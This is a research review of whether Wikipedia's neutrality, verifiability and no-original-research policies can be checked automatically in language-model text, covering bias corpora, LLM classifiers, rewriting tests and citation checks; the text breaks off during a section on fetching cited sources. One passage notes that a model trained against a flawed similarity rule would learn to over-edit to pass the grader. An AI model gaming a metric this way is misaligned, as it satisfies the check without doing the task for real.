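# Can Wikipedia's Neutrality, Verifiability and No-Original-Research Policies Be Enforced Automatically in Language-Model Output?

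## The three policies and what a machine would have to check

Wikipedia's volunteer editors work under three core content policies. Neutral point of view (NPOV) governs how an article presents the views on its subject. Verifiability means that readers can check a claim against a reliable published source. The policy against original research bars facts and conclusions that no such source states.

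Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write encyclopedia articles, but they often break these rules. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned using them to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions. Under automatic enforcement, a program, or checker, would catch violations instead of a volunteer. The policies require quite different judgements, so a checker that does well on one may be useless on another.

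### The policies

Editors of English Wikipedia must represent every significant view that reliable sources have published on a topic "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias." *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) divides this duty into tone and due weight. Tone concerns wording, so an editor may not state an opinion as fact ("so-and-so is the greatest") or a settled fact as opinion ("Scientists believe that the Earth is round"). Due weight means covering each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, so the article on the Earth leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article.

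The opposite mistake is false balance, which gives a minority view the same standing as the mainstream one. Editors warn one another against a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a program of extermination and David Irving disputes it. The tone is fine, but the sentence presents a near-universal view and a tiny minority's as a disagreement between two individuals.

A neutral article can be harsh, since a fair summary of harsh sources will be harsh too. Bias does not disqualify a source either. For example, a one-sided government statement may still be the best evidence of that government's position.

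Wikipedia's verifiability policy is narrower. It requires an inline citation for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or probably will. The cited source must be reliable, which roughly means a publication with a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking, and it must directly support the material. A source does this only if the information is explicitly present in it, so the reader does not have to infer it. The burden of proof is on the editor who adds the material, and being sure that it is true is not enough. A print-only book or a paywalled article is as acceptable as a free web page, which will matter for software. Editors may still agree to leave a verifiable fact out of the article.

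Wikipedia defines original research as material for which no reliable published source exists. A claim meets the policy if such a source exists anywhere, in any language, even if the article does not cite it. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" can stand without a footnote.

The policy also covers synthesis, in which a writer combines A from one source with B from another to imply a conclusion C that neither states. The standard example says that the United Nations aims to maintain international peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars". If the second half is reworded as "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars", the same facts imply the opposite. Such an argument becomes acceptable once a reliable source has made it about the article's topic. Routine arithmetic, such as working out a person's age, is exempt if editors agree that the result is correct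 and meaningful.

Editors settle the many doubtful cases under these rules by discussion. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit stands until someone disputes it. The parties then argue on the article's talk page, and if they can't resolve the dispute, they can ask an uninvolved editor for an opinion, post to a noticeboard or invite comments from the wider community. They weigh the quality of the arguments instead of counting votes. Administrators can block disruptive users but do not rule on content. If the parties can't agree, the article usually goes back to the version from before the dispute, though contentious material about a living person is often removed. In a hard case, the correct answer may therefore be the outcome of a discussion that nobody has held yet, and some editors see neutrality as a feature of that process more than of any finished text.

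### What each judgement needs as input

A checker does not have to know what is true. As Saez-Trumper (2019) observed in *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia*, the three policies hand the job of assessing credibility to third parties, the reliable sources. What the checker has to know is what those sources state, and how much of that it needs varies a great deal. Take an invented passage from an article about a desalination plant:

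> Port Ellery's visionary desalination plant has supplied 40 percent of the town's drinking water since 2019. Over the same years the number of seals in the bay has fallen by half.

The first sentence cites a newspaper report and the second a wildlife survey.

"Visionary" is praise in the encyclopedia's own voice. A program could catch it from these two sentences alone. Johnson and colleagues consider simple classifiers that work on an excerpt, or on an excerpt and one source, largely adequate for tone. But wording alone does not always show whether a term is neutral. Their example is "dictator", which can be a slur in one article and a fair reflection of the sources in another.

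Checking verifiability requires comparing the claim with the cited source and judging whether the newspaper is reliable. If the newspaper reported in 2019 that engineers had designed the plant to supply 40 percent of the town's water, the citation would be real and the figure would match, but the article would be presenting a design target as a result. Nobody could find this error by reading the passage alone. If the report is behind a paywall, a program without access cannot decide whether it supports the claim, whereas an editor can ask a colleague with a subscription.

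Suppose an editor repairs the first sentence, and the survey does confirm the fall in seals. Each sentence now has support, but together they suggest that the plant drove the seals away, although the survey never mentions the plant and the newspaper never mentions seals. A checker that takes one sentence and one source at a time will pass both. To catch the synthesis, it needs all the sources that the passage joins and must detect what "over the same years" implies. Even then, a marine biologist may have published the same argument about Port Ellery, in which case the passage only lacks a citation. The cited sources are enough to raise a suspicion of synthesis, but confirming it requires searching for a source that may not exist.

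Even if the biologist's paper exists, due weight determines whether the seals belong in the article and at what length. One sentence in a two-sentence passage is far too much if two hundred published accounts of the plant discuss its cost and energy use and only one discusses seals, but it is too little if fisheries agencies and journals have written about little else. To judge this, a machine would need the whole body of reliable literature on the plant, including texts the passage does not cite.

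Johnson and colleagues sketch what a program would have to do: extract an article's claims, estimate how prominent each one is, and compare the result with outside sources. Someone must also choose whether to compare the article with the references it already has or with a wider set. Using only the existing references takes far less work, but it will pass an article whose references are one-sided. Johnson and colleagues also point out that coverage of a topic can be biased even where each article is fair, as when editors have written up every scandal on one side of a controversy and few on the other.

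### Flagging, correcting, blocking and training

"Enforce" can mean at least four things. A checker can flag a sentence and leave the decision to an editor, much as volunteers now attach a "citation needed" tag. It can correct the sentence, which in the Port Ellery passage might mean deleting "visionary". It can block the text, keeping an edit off the page or a chatbot's answer from the user. Or developers can train a model to write compliant text from the start.

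*WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, includes a prompt that illustrates correction. The prompt summarizes the NPOV policy and instructs the model to neutralize a biased sentence or paragraph in as few changes as possible. One principle it lists is to indicate the relative prominence of opposing views, but the prompt supplies no sources, so a model can follow that principle only from memory. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) illustrates the training approach. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for better outputs. The paper defines its task by passages from the same policy, which human writers read before writing example answers.

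The harm an error does depends on how the checker is used, so a checker could easily be good enough for flagging but not for blocking. A mistaken flag wastes a minute of an editor's time. A mistaken correction can replace a blunt but accurate sentence with a smooth one that no source supports, and a mistaken block removes sound text, possibly without anyone knowing it was there. With training, there is no separate decision to review.

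### Scoring a checker

A checker's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real violations that it flags. Suppose 50 sentences in a collection of 1,000 break a policy, and a checker flags 80 sentences, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Accuracy, the share of all sentences judged correctly, would mislead here because a program that never flagged anything would score 95 percent.

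Precision also depends on how common violations are. The checker in this example wrongly flags 40 of 950 sound sentences, about 4 percent. In a cleaner collection with 5 violations in 1,000 sentences, the checker would, at the same rates, find 4 of them and raise about 42 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 9 percent. A score from a test set in which half the sentences are biased is therefore a poor guide to how well the tool would work on ordinary articles.

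Researchers often have no list of violations to count for a whole article, so they use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare articles by research agents, which are language models that search the web in many steps and write a report with citations, with human-written Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. For each pair, Gemini had to pick a winner on each of 39 criteria. To test the judge, human annotators made the same choices for ten pairs, 390 decisions in all. Gemini's choices matched theirs in 326 cases (83.6 percent), while coin flips would have matched about half. The weakest of the six judges tested matched 72.3 percent.

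That is decent agreement, but it combines criteria for prose, coverage and neutrality, so it does not show how reliable the judge is on neutrality alone. Both articles in a comparison might also break a policy, so winning does not establish compliance.

### Which parts of the policies have tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which developers can compare models. In *Wikimedia data for AI*, Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) matched the three policies to existing benchmarks in a table. For each policy, they looked for two kinds of test, one for writing compliant text and one for judging existing text.

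Verifiability had both kinds of test. FreshWiki scores the citations in articles that a model writes in English, and Citation Needed tests whether a model can tell that a statement requires a citation, in English, French and Italian. Biased language also had both, drawn from the activity of English Wikipedia's editors. For original research, the table lists WildHallucinations, which looks for invented claims in a model's writing on a given topic, and FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a source supports a claim. These are useful tests of invention and support, but neither is designed to detect synthesis. The repaired Port Ellery passage would pass a FEVER-style check if each sentence were checked separately.

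Johnson, Kaffee and Redi found almost no benchmarks for due weight. The closest one for writing was WikiContradict, which covers only the case where two reliable sources contradict each other. For judging whether an existing article represents its subject fairly, the table lists "None". They wanted a benchmark that would show whether a summary of many documents weights each claim by its support across them, without inflating fringe theories mentioned in the documents. They noted another gap, the assessment of source reliability, but thought it unlikely that anyone would fill it and undesirable to leave that work to AI. Such assessments change as publications change and come out of long discussions among editors.

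Researchers who build article-writing systems have mostly not measured whether the output follows Wikipedia's content policies. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reviews 51 studies on generating content for Wikipedia. Forty-four used computational metrics, largely the similarity between the generated text and a reference text, which cannot show whether the generated text follows the policies. Only four had experienced editors evaluate the output.

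Since 2024, researchers have begun to test for due weight. Wang and colleagues include neutrality among their criteria and use recent Good Articles as the standard of comparison. A Good Article has passed a volunteer's review against six published criteria, including due weight. The test therefore compares an agent's article with one human article rather than the whole literature. This makes the test practical, but an agent might get no credit for finding an important view that the human writers missed.

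*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses no reference article. Four language models rated articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by a model, against a definition of neutrality that includes proportional treatment of viewpoints. All four ratings were within one point of each other on 91 percent of the Wikipedia articles but identical on only 34 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.42 for Wikipedia and 0.38 for Grokipedia. Because agreement was this modest, the verdict on a single article depends a good deal on which model rates it.

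*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) comes closest to the missing benchmark. It compares two ways to measure whether a summary fairly represents its source documents. Checking the measures against human judgement required people to read every document in a set, so the researchers used only 25 sets of eight short Amazon product reviews. Customer reviews can reasonably be given equal weight, but a version of this test for Wikipedia would first need someone to decide how much each source counts, because a geology textbook and a flat-Earth pamphlet can't be treated as equals.

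## Detecting and rewriting non-neutral wording

More data exists on wording than on any of the other judgements these policies require. When an editor fixes a biased sentence, the article's history keeps both versions, often with a note giving the reason. Researchers have collected well over a hundred thousand of these edits and used them to train small models and, more recently, to test large ones. Programs have become good at finding the loaded word in a sentence that someone has already labelled biased, but they are still poor at deciding whether a sentence is biased.

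### From edit comments to a corpus

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, started from 7,464 articles that had been in Wikipedia's category of neutrality disputes. They kept the edits whose comment mentioned "POV" or "NPOV", assuming that each one replaced biased text with unbiased text. They dropped edits longer than five words, which left 16,819.

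They then read a sample of 100. In 57, the problem was framing bias, which is the use of words that express praise or favor one side, such as "McMansions" for large homes or "liberated" instead of "captured". The other 43 showed epistemological bias, where the wording makes a claim sound more or less believable than it should. For example, "revealed" presupposes that what follows is true, while "claimed" suggests that it is not. Whether such wording is biased depends on the facts. "Revealed" is fine if reliable sources agree that what follows is true, but biased if only one side believes it, so a program given only the sentence cannot reliably tell.

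Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) scaled the method up in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* to build the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, now the standard test set for this problem. They found 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 whose comments gave neutrality as the reason. To make it more likely that each edit was meant to fix bias, they excluded revisions that touched more than one sentence, changed almost nothing or more than half the words, fixed spelling or grammar, or added a reference or link. They then matched each old sentence with its replacement, which gave 181,496 pairs. In 55,503 of these, the editor had changed or deleted a single word. A separate file holds 385,639 "neutral" sentences that were next to an edited sentence and that the editor left unchanged.

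When the researchers checked 500 pairs by hand, 58 percent showed framing bias and 25 percent epistemological bias. Another 12 percent showed what they call demographic bias, as in a sentence that assumes a programmer is a man. In the remaining 5.6 percent, the edit was unrelated to bias. Experienced editors also make a larger share of neutrality edits than of edits in general. People with less than a month on Wikipedia made 15 percent of the neutrality edits but 34 percent of a random sample of edits.

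The filters limit what the corpus can test, because they keep only bias that an editor could fix inside one sentence without touching a reference. They exclude edits that balanced a paragraph by adding the opposing view with its source, and edits that cut a section down to its proper length. So even a model with a perfect score on this corpus would have been tested on tone but not on due weight. Each label is also one editor's decision at one time. That editor could read the rest of the article and its talk page, whereas the models in most of these tests see a single sentence.

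### Finding the loaded word

Recasens and colleagues built a program to find the one word that an editor had changed in a sentence. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability that each word was the one changed. The estimate was based on the word itself, its neighbours and its grammatical role, and on published lists of hedges, emotive words and verbs that presuppose what follows them.

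On 230 test sentences, the model's first guess was right 34 percent of the time, and the right word was among its top three guesses 59 percent of the time. Searching for entries on Wikipedia's list of words to avoid found the right word only 10 percent of the time. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, also judged each sentence, and their most popular answer was right 37 percent of the time. Pairs of workers chose the same word in only 41 percent of cases.

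The task is hard because recognizing a biased word can require knowing the subject. Given a sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", both the program and the crowd wrongly picked "eschew". The editor had replaced "orthodox", which isn't a loaded word in general but favors one side when the dispute is over which theology is correct.

By 2019, Pryzant and colleagues had built a detector that outperformed crowdworkers. It used BERT, an early neural language model that represents each word based on the words around it, and was trained on about 54,000 of the sentence pairs in which an editor had changed one word. On new sentences, it identified the word the editor had changed in 76 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for crowdworkers. It also took some account of context, deleting "dominant" from a sentence comparing peoples and religions but leaving it in a description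 of a boxer's winning performance.

Both tests start from a sentence that an editor has already judged non-neutral. They measure whether a program can locate the bias, which helps a person who is about to fix it. A checker running over whole articles must first detect whether there is any bias. Hube and Fetahu (2018) trained a neural classifier for this task in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, using statements annotated for biased language. It reached a precision of about 92 percent on their own collection, but precision does not measure how much bias the classifier missed.

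Wikipedia's own Tone Check similarly detects promotional wording while a person is typing. Johnson and colleagues consider such classifiers adequate for tone but are warier of sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is. Sentiment analysis usually can't distinguish a neutral sentence about someone's death from a hostile sentence about something harmless.

A trained classifier needs many past decisions to learn from, which most Wikipedias don't have. *WETBench* extended the corpus to Portuguese and Vietnamese, and to whole paragraphs in English. Vietnamese Wikipedia had so few neutrality edits that the researchers had to loosen the filters to collect enough. They trained classifiers to tell the biased versions from the repaired ones, but despite extensive tuning, those for Vietnamese and for English paragraphs did only slightly better than chance. Good performance on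 English sentences therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in other languages or on longer English passages.

### Asking a general-purpose model

A large language model might get around this shortage, since it can read the policy itself and needs no training on past decisions. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of that idea in *Seeing Like an AI*. They asked three models to label each of 300 sentences from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus "biased" or "neutral". Half the sentences were biased originals and half were editors' repaired versions.

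They varied how the prompt defined neutrality and whether it included ten labelled examples on the same topic. A minimal prompt gave no definition, a second listed five principles from Wikipedia's policy, and a third narrowed those principles to wording, the only kind of violation in the corpus. Testing three models on all six prompt versions gave 18 conditions and 5,358 usable answers. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

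| Accuracy (percent) | No definition | No definition, with examples | Policy principles | Policy principles, with examples | Wording principles | Wording principles, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 57 | 56 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Mistral Medium | 57 | 61 | 60 | 57 | 59 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 59 | 61 | 63 | 59 | 61 | 60 |

The average was 58 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any of the models.

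The best score in the table is 63 percent, but the abstract's figure of 64 percent comes from a side experiment in which GPT-4's prompt contained 20 examples, each with a written rationale. The researchers tested it on 90 sentences, the 30 percent of the edits they had held back. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and they call the two results statistically indistinguishable. In other attempts to improve its score, GPT-4 reached 61 percent with a prompt it had written and refined itself, and 60 percent when it had to name the type of bias before giving its answer.

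ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium erred in opposite directions. Only half of the sentences were biased, but ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 percent of them biased without examples and 59 percent with examples. Mistral Medium called too many sentences neutral, and GPT-4's mistakes were about evenly divided. All three models had the same sentences and prompts, so the differences came from the models. An encyclopedia that switched from ChatGPT 3.5 to Mistral Medium would in practice change the policy it enforced, even if the written policy stayed the same.

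In more recent evidence, too, models seem to apply a standard of neutrality they already have, which a paragraph of policy changes only a little. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* repeated its ratings of 100 pairs of articles after deleting the definition of neutrality from the prompt. About 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same, and only about 4 percent switched between favourable and unfavourable bias.

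Most sentences in the test by Ashkinaze and colleagues were either easy for nearly every combination of model and prompt or hard for nearly every one. The easy ones contained an obviously loaded word or phrase, such as "brilliant", "proud tradition" or "pristine and unspoiled". "Visionary" in the Port Ellery passage would have been another easy case. The hard ones included plain statements that a bill protects Americans from discrimination based on their genetic information and that some people can see across Lake Michigan on a clear day. An editor had changed both for neutrality, but it is difficult to tell why from the sentences alone.

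Reliance on giveaway words also caused false alarms. One neutral sentence said that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged "hypocrite" as an opinion stated as fact, although the sentence attributed the word to the advertisement, as the policy requires. ChatGPT 3.5 flagged "Zionist" in a description of Lehi, a Zionist paramilitary group in British-ruled Palestine.

### Newer models and other prompts

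*Seeing Like an AI* came out in May 2026, but its models date from 2023 and early 2024. Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026) tested more recent ones in *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*. They gave 400 sentences from the same corpus to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. They used four increasingly detailed prompts: a bare instruction, a short list of policy principles, a fuller explanation of each principle, and that explanation with examples.

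Sonnet 4.5 with the full explanation did best, classifying 69 percent of the 400 sentences correctly. It missed 64 of the 201 biased sentences and wrongly flagged 60 of the 199 neutral ones. With the bare instruction, the same model scored 52 percent because it called 378 of the sentences neutral.

Ahamed and colleagues conclude that prompt design matters more than anything else, which seems to contradict the flat results in the table above. The prompts' wording may explain the difference. Their three richer prompts all say that even a slight violation counts as biased, and the bare one does not. Ashkinaze and colleagues include a similar instruction in every prompt, even the one without a definition. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have improved mainly because the richer prompts set a threshold for bias, and only a little because they explained the policy. Nobody has tested the instruction on its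 own. Models also apply very different thresholds. Given the same short list of principles, Claude 3 Haiku flagged 353 sentences and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 166.

Sonnet 4.5 scored 69 percent with the explanation alone and 67 percent with examples added, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the examples were poor, though. One replaces "claims to cure cancer" with "is used to treat cancer", which gives a dubious remedy more credit than the original wording did.

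The difference between 69 and 63 percent is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two studies drew their neutral sentences from different places. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the corrected versions of biased sentences, which share a subject and most of their words with the originals. Ahamed and colleagues used unedited neighbouring sentences, which are probably easier to tell apart from biased text. The fairest comparison is between two small models that Ahamed and colleagues tested, released a year and a half apart. Claude 3 Haiku's best score was 60 percent and Haiku 4.5's was 65.5 percent.

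They also report that Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the labels on 64 percent of medical sentences, against 27 percent of political ones. Such a difference is plausible, since partisan wording tends to be blunt. But the medical figure represents nine sentences out of 14, and the 31.4 percent reported for legal text is impossible with a sample of nine sentences.

No one appears to have published scores on this corpus for any model released in 2026. Stronger models will need to do much better to be useful on ordinary articles, where biased sentences are far rarer than in these tests. If one sentence in 20 were biased, Sonnet 4.5 at its best would catch 34 of the 50 biased sentences in 1,000 and wrongly flag about 286 others, so roughly one flag in nine would be correct.

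Porios, Guerin and Schneier, in *Assessing the Neutrality of Edits on Wikipedia*, a work in progress from June 2024, collected 21,530 edits to 62 Wikipedia articles, most of them about the war in Gaza. They labelled 300 of the edits by hand according to whether each made the article more neutral, made it less neutral or had no effect. GPT-4 agreed with 64.5 percent of their labels, while a program that always answered "no effect" would have agreed with 78 percent. GPT-4 labelled 40 edits as making an article less neutral, but only nine of these matched the hand labels, and it missed another 16 edits that the researchers had labelled that way.

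GPT-4 also had less information than the human labellers. The labelling rules covered the accuracy of the sources and the discussion on the talk page, while GPT-4 saw only the text that the edit had changed. Porios and colleagues trained a small neural network that also used the editor's name and history and an estimate of how likely other editors were to undo the edit. The network scored 69 percent on F1, which combines precision and recall, and GPT-4 scored 67 percent, but the test set of 50 edits is too small for that difference to be meaningful.

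### Models, labels or task?

Part of the problem is the models. A stronger model could well avoid plain errors such as misreading the sentence about the Obama advertisement. Bayer and Bri point out in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a July 2026 research roundup in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that ChatGPT 3.5 came out in November 2022. But the gain from Claude 3 Haiku to Haiku 4.5 is small given how enormously models improved at most other tasks over that period. All these models were also trained on Wikipedia and may have seen the edits in question, which if anything should have helped them.

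Bad labels also explain some of the errors. A perfect checker would score 63 percent only if 37 percent of the labels were wrong, but in the hand check of the corpus, only 5.6 percent of the edits were unrelated to bias. When Ashkinaze and colleagues simulated that much noise by randomly switching 5.6 percent of the "biased" labels, average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

However, these checks don't establish that the sentences labeled "neutral" are acceptable. The hand check tested only whether each edit was about bias, not whether the edited sentence was neutral, and the simulation left the "neutral" labels unchanged. The models did worse on these sentences, getting 53 percent right, compared with 63 percent of the biased ones. Some of the labels are clearly doubtful. In one pair, the original sentence said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions,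 and the editor changed this to "treats", which the corpus labels neutral. A model that correctly applied the policy and objected to the edited sentence would be marked wrong.

The task itself probably affects models' scores most. One sentence about a professional wrestler calls his persona a "gimmick". GPT-4 removed the word, which the editor had kept, and Ashkinaze and colleagues cite this as a case where the model arguably applied the policy more faithfully than the editor. In wrestling, though, "gimmick" is the ordinary term for a performer's character. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the wording is neutral, and the same is true of "orthodox" and the view across Lake Michigan. The test also requires a yes-or-no answer even though neutrality is a matter of degree, so a model can lose points just for using a different threshold from the editor's.

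How much each cause contributes depends on how often experienced editors, shown only these sentences, would agree with the labels, which nobody has measured. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that a panel of editors would be the ideal baseline but is hard to recruit. If such a panel scored 70 percent, Sonnet 4.5 would already be about as good as the test allows. If it scored 90, the models would still have much room to improve. The poor agreement among crowdworkers makes the lower figure more believable, but they were not editors. Giving the same panel the full articles would show how much the missing context lowers its score.

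### Rewriting the sentence

Correction is easier in one respect. If a person has already flagged the sentence, the program doesn't have to decide whether anything is wrong. Pryzant and colleagues built two systems for this. One rewrites the sentence in a single pass. The other joins their word detector to a separate component that does the editing. The detector gives each word a probability *p* of being biased, and the system uses it to adjust *h*, the list of numbers by which the editing component represents that word:

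*h*′ = *h* + *p* × *v*

Here *v* is a fixed list of numbers, learned in training, that in effect marks a word for change. A word with a probability near zero goes through almost unchanged. A person can set the probabilities by hand to direct the system to a particular word.

On 1,000 test sentences, the two-part system reproduced the editor's exact wording 46 percent of the time and the single-pass system 45 percent. Exact matching is a strict standard because there is often more than one good way to fix a sentence. When the researchers examined 50 of the failures, about 40 percent were acceptable neutral versions that differed from the editor's. Most of the rest kept the biased wording or were garbled.

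The system sometimes made a sentence sound neutral but less accurate. When the researchers directed it to the word "massacre" in a sentence about the Lapa massacre, it wrote "Lapa incident". It could not check whether a massacre had taken place. Pryzant and colleagues therefore call fact-checking a necessary next step, because a word that presupposes something true is not biased.

Large language models write far better English, but they typically change too much. In the second half of their study, Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences, either directly or after first writing a critique, and each way with and without an instruction to change as few words as possible. They compared the words GPT-4 removed with those the Wikipedia editor had removed, leaving out very common words such as "the". Recall is the share of the editor's removals that GPT-4 also made, and precision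 is the share of GPT-4's removals that the editor had also made.

| How GPT-4 rewrote the sentence | Words added or removed, on average | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique first | 25.9 | 89% | 29% |
| Critique first, told to change little | 12.9 | 82% | 36% |
| Directly | 10.5 | 77% | 37% |
| Directly, told to change little | 6.2 | 67% | 47% |

The editors changed 3.8 words on average. Across all four methods, GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the editors had removed, but this measure, recall, rises with the amount of rewriting, and a program that deleted the whole sentence would score 100 percent. Even the method that changed the fewest words changed more than the editors did, and it left in a third of the words they had removed.

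In one typical pair, the original began, "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java", and went on in flawed English to say that this was "especially because" they think it out of date. The editor only replaced "Unfortunately" with "Nowadays". GPT-4, rewriting directly, dropped "Unfortunately" too, but it also corrected the grammar and changed the reason to "possibly because it is perceived as out of date". "Possibly" adds a doubt that was not in the original and that GPT-4 had no source for, which is a small case of the epistemological bias that the exercise was meant to remove.

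Editors mostly neutralized text by cutting words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. Two of the researchers reviewed 48 of its rewrites and found unneeded additions in 14, but no invented facts. Most of the additions were hedges or attempts at balance, such as a reminder to check the official documentation in a sentence about software. Sometimes the new wording was no better than the old. An editor had deleted "noted" before the name of the photographer Mathew Brady, but one GPT-4 rewrite instead described him as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

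Ordinary readers still tended to prefer GPT-4's rewrites to those of human editors. The researchers showed 147 people in the United States a biased sentence and two rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, which had been told to make minimal changes. Participants weren't told which was which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70 percent of the time and as more fluent 61 percent of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people could also answer that there was no substantial difference. They did so about a fifth of the time, but when they had a preference, they still tended to favour GPT-4's version.

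Smoother prose may account for part of this result. GPT-4 corrected grammar that the editors had left alone, and readers can easily mistake a smooth sentence for a neutral one. The participants also had no access to the articles or their sources, so they could not have noticed when a rewrite dropped a fact or added an unsupported "possibly". The experiment does show that readers and editors want different things from a rewrite, and the community that uses a rewriting tool should decide which of them it serves. Bayer and Bri suggest that editors may keep their changes small partly out of courtesy to whoever wrote the sentence, which no test of neutrality would detect.

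Examples can teach a model to change less when it rewrites biased sentences. In *WETBench*, GPT-4o mini rewrote such sentences using a definition of the neutrality policy and zero to five sample rewrites. The researchers compared its wording with the editor's using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. For English sentences, the score rose from 0.36 with no examples to 0.56 with four. A trained classifier judged about nine in ten rewrites to be neutral in both cases. The examples seem to have shown the model how little editors change, which the definition had not conveyed.

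*Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses an LLM judge to decide whether a rewrite fully fixes a given neutrality violation. It automatically fails any rewrite whose characters are more than 98 percent similar to the original, so that a model can't earn credit for returning the sentence unchanged. But deleting one short word from a long sentence can leave the text more than 98 percent similar. The rule could therefore fail the repair an editor would make, and a model trained to satisfy it would learn to change more than necessary.

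Ashkinaze and colleagues gave GPT-4 only sentences that an editor had marked as biased to rewrite, so the results do not show whether it would leave a neutral sentence alone. That ability is crucial for automatic correction, because a detector also flags neutral sentences. If Sonnet 4.5 did the flagging at the rates it achieved in its best test, in articles where one sentence in 20 is biased, the rewriting model would receive more than eight neutral sentences for every biased one, each with an instruction to fix it.

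## Checking whether a cited source supports a claim

A sentence can be neutral and true but still cite sources that don't support it. On October 8, 2025, English Wikipedia's front page featured its article on the video game *Terraria*, which said that the game had sold over 64 million copies. The article cited a news story about sales of a different game, *The Witcher 3*, and a list of best-selling games, neither of which supported the figure. According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, a language model detected the mismatch and pointed to an announcement by the game's developer that did give the number.

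A program can easily check that a cited source exists, but a real source may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers that three language models had given in answers to biomedical questions. An LLM judge found that 37 percent of the papers supported the claim, 47 percent supported part of it and 16 percent were the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support deeper in some papers. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, reports a similar pattern. Only 7 percent of the articles that a detector flagged as AI-written had invented sources, but over two-thirds failed when people compared claims with the sources cited for them.

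A source supports, or entails, a claim if its text is enough to establish the claim. Current models judge this fairly well when they have a clear claim and the full text of the source, but on Wikipedia a program often can't get either.

### From a citation to a claim

In early 2026, a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, started testing whether software could check new citations. The researcher kept a public log, *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, on Phabricator, the foundation's site for tracking software work. Each check has five steps: find the citation, isolate the claim it is cited for, fetch the source, extract the source's text, and judge whether that text supports the claim.

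The researcher started with 300 edits from December 2025 that Wikipedia's software had tagged as adding a reference. Eight were no longer readable because someone had since deleted the revision. Another 41 did not yield a claim with a web address. Twenty of those had a citation with no address, usually to something like a book. Thirteen didn't seem to add a citation, and a few spot checks suggested that the editor had only moved an old one. In the other eight, the citation was in a table, an infobox or a paragraph of its own, with no clear claim attached. That left 251 pairs of a claim and a web address.

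Even where there is a claim, a program has to decide where it begins and ends. The foundation's prototype takes the whole sentence that contains the citation. *AI Source Verification*, a tool by the editor Alaexis that volunteers already use, takes the text between the citation and the previous one, or the start of the paragraph. Suppose a sentence gives the opening date of the Port Ellery plant with one citation and its share of the water supply with another. The prototype would compare the whole sentence with each source and could find that neither supports it, because each covers only half. The volunteer tool would separate the halves, but the model might receive the second as a fragment that doesn't name the plant.

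A language model can instead split sentences into claims and word each one so that it makes sense alone. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to break sentences from 1,485 biographies into single facts, with a second version of each that filled in names and other context. They found the results highly faithful to the articles, but warned that a split can misrepresent the original sentence.

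They also point out that most research assumes that every sentence that needs a citation has one, but people don't write that way. An editor may cite a source once at the start of a paragraph if the rest clearly draws on it, or put several citations together at the end. A program that pairs each citation with its own sentence will treat most of such a paragraph as uncited. If the citations are at the end, it will also compare the last sentence with sources for earlier ones. Some claims can only be checked by reading several sources together, which neither the foundation's prototype nor the volunteer tools can handle well.

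### Fetching and reading the source

When the foundation's researcher requested the 251 web addresses, 192 returned a page. Another 46 returned an error, usually because the site refused the request, though in five cases the page no longer existed. The other 13 never responded. These numbers would vary with the computer making the request, since many sites treat a known data center differently from a home connection. The share of dead pages would also grow over time. Archived copies help, but some sites now block the Internet Archive.

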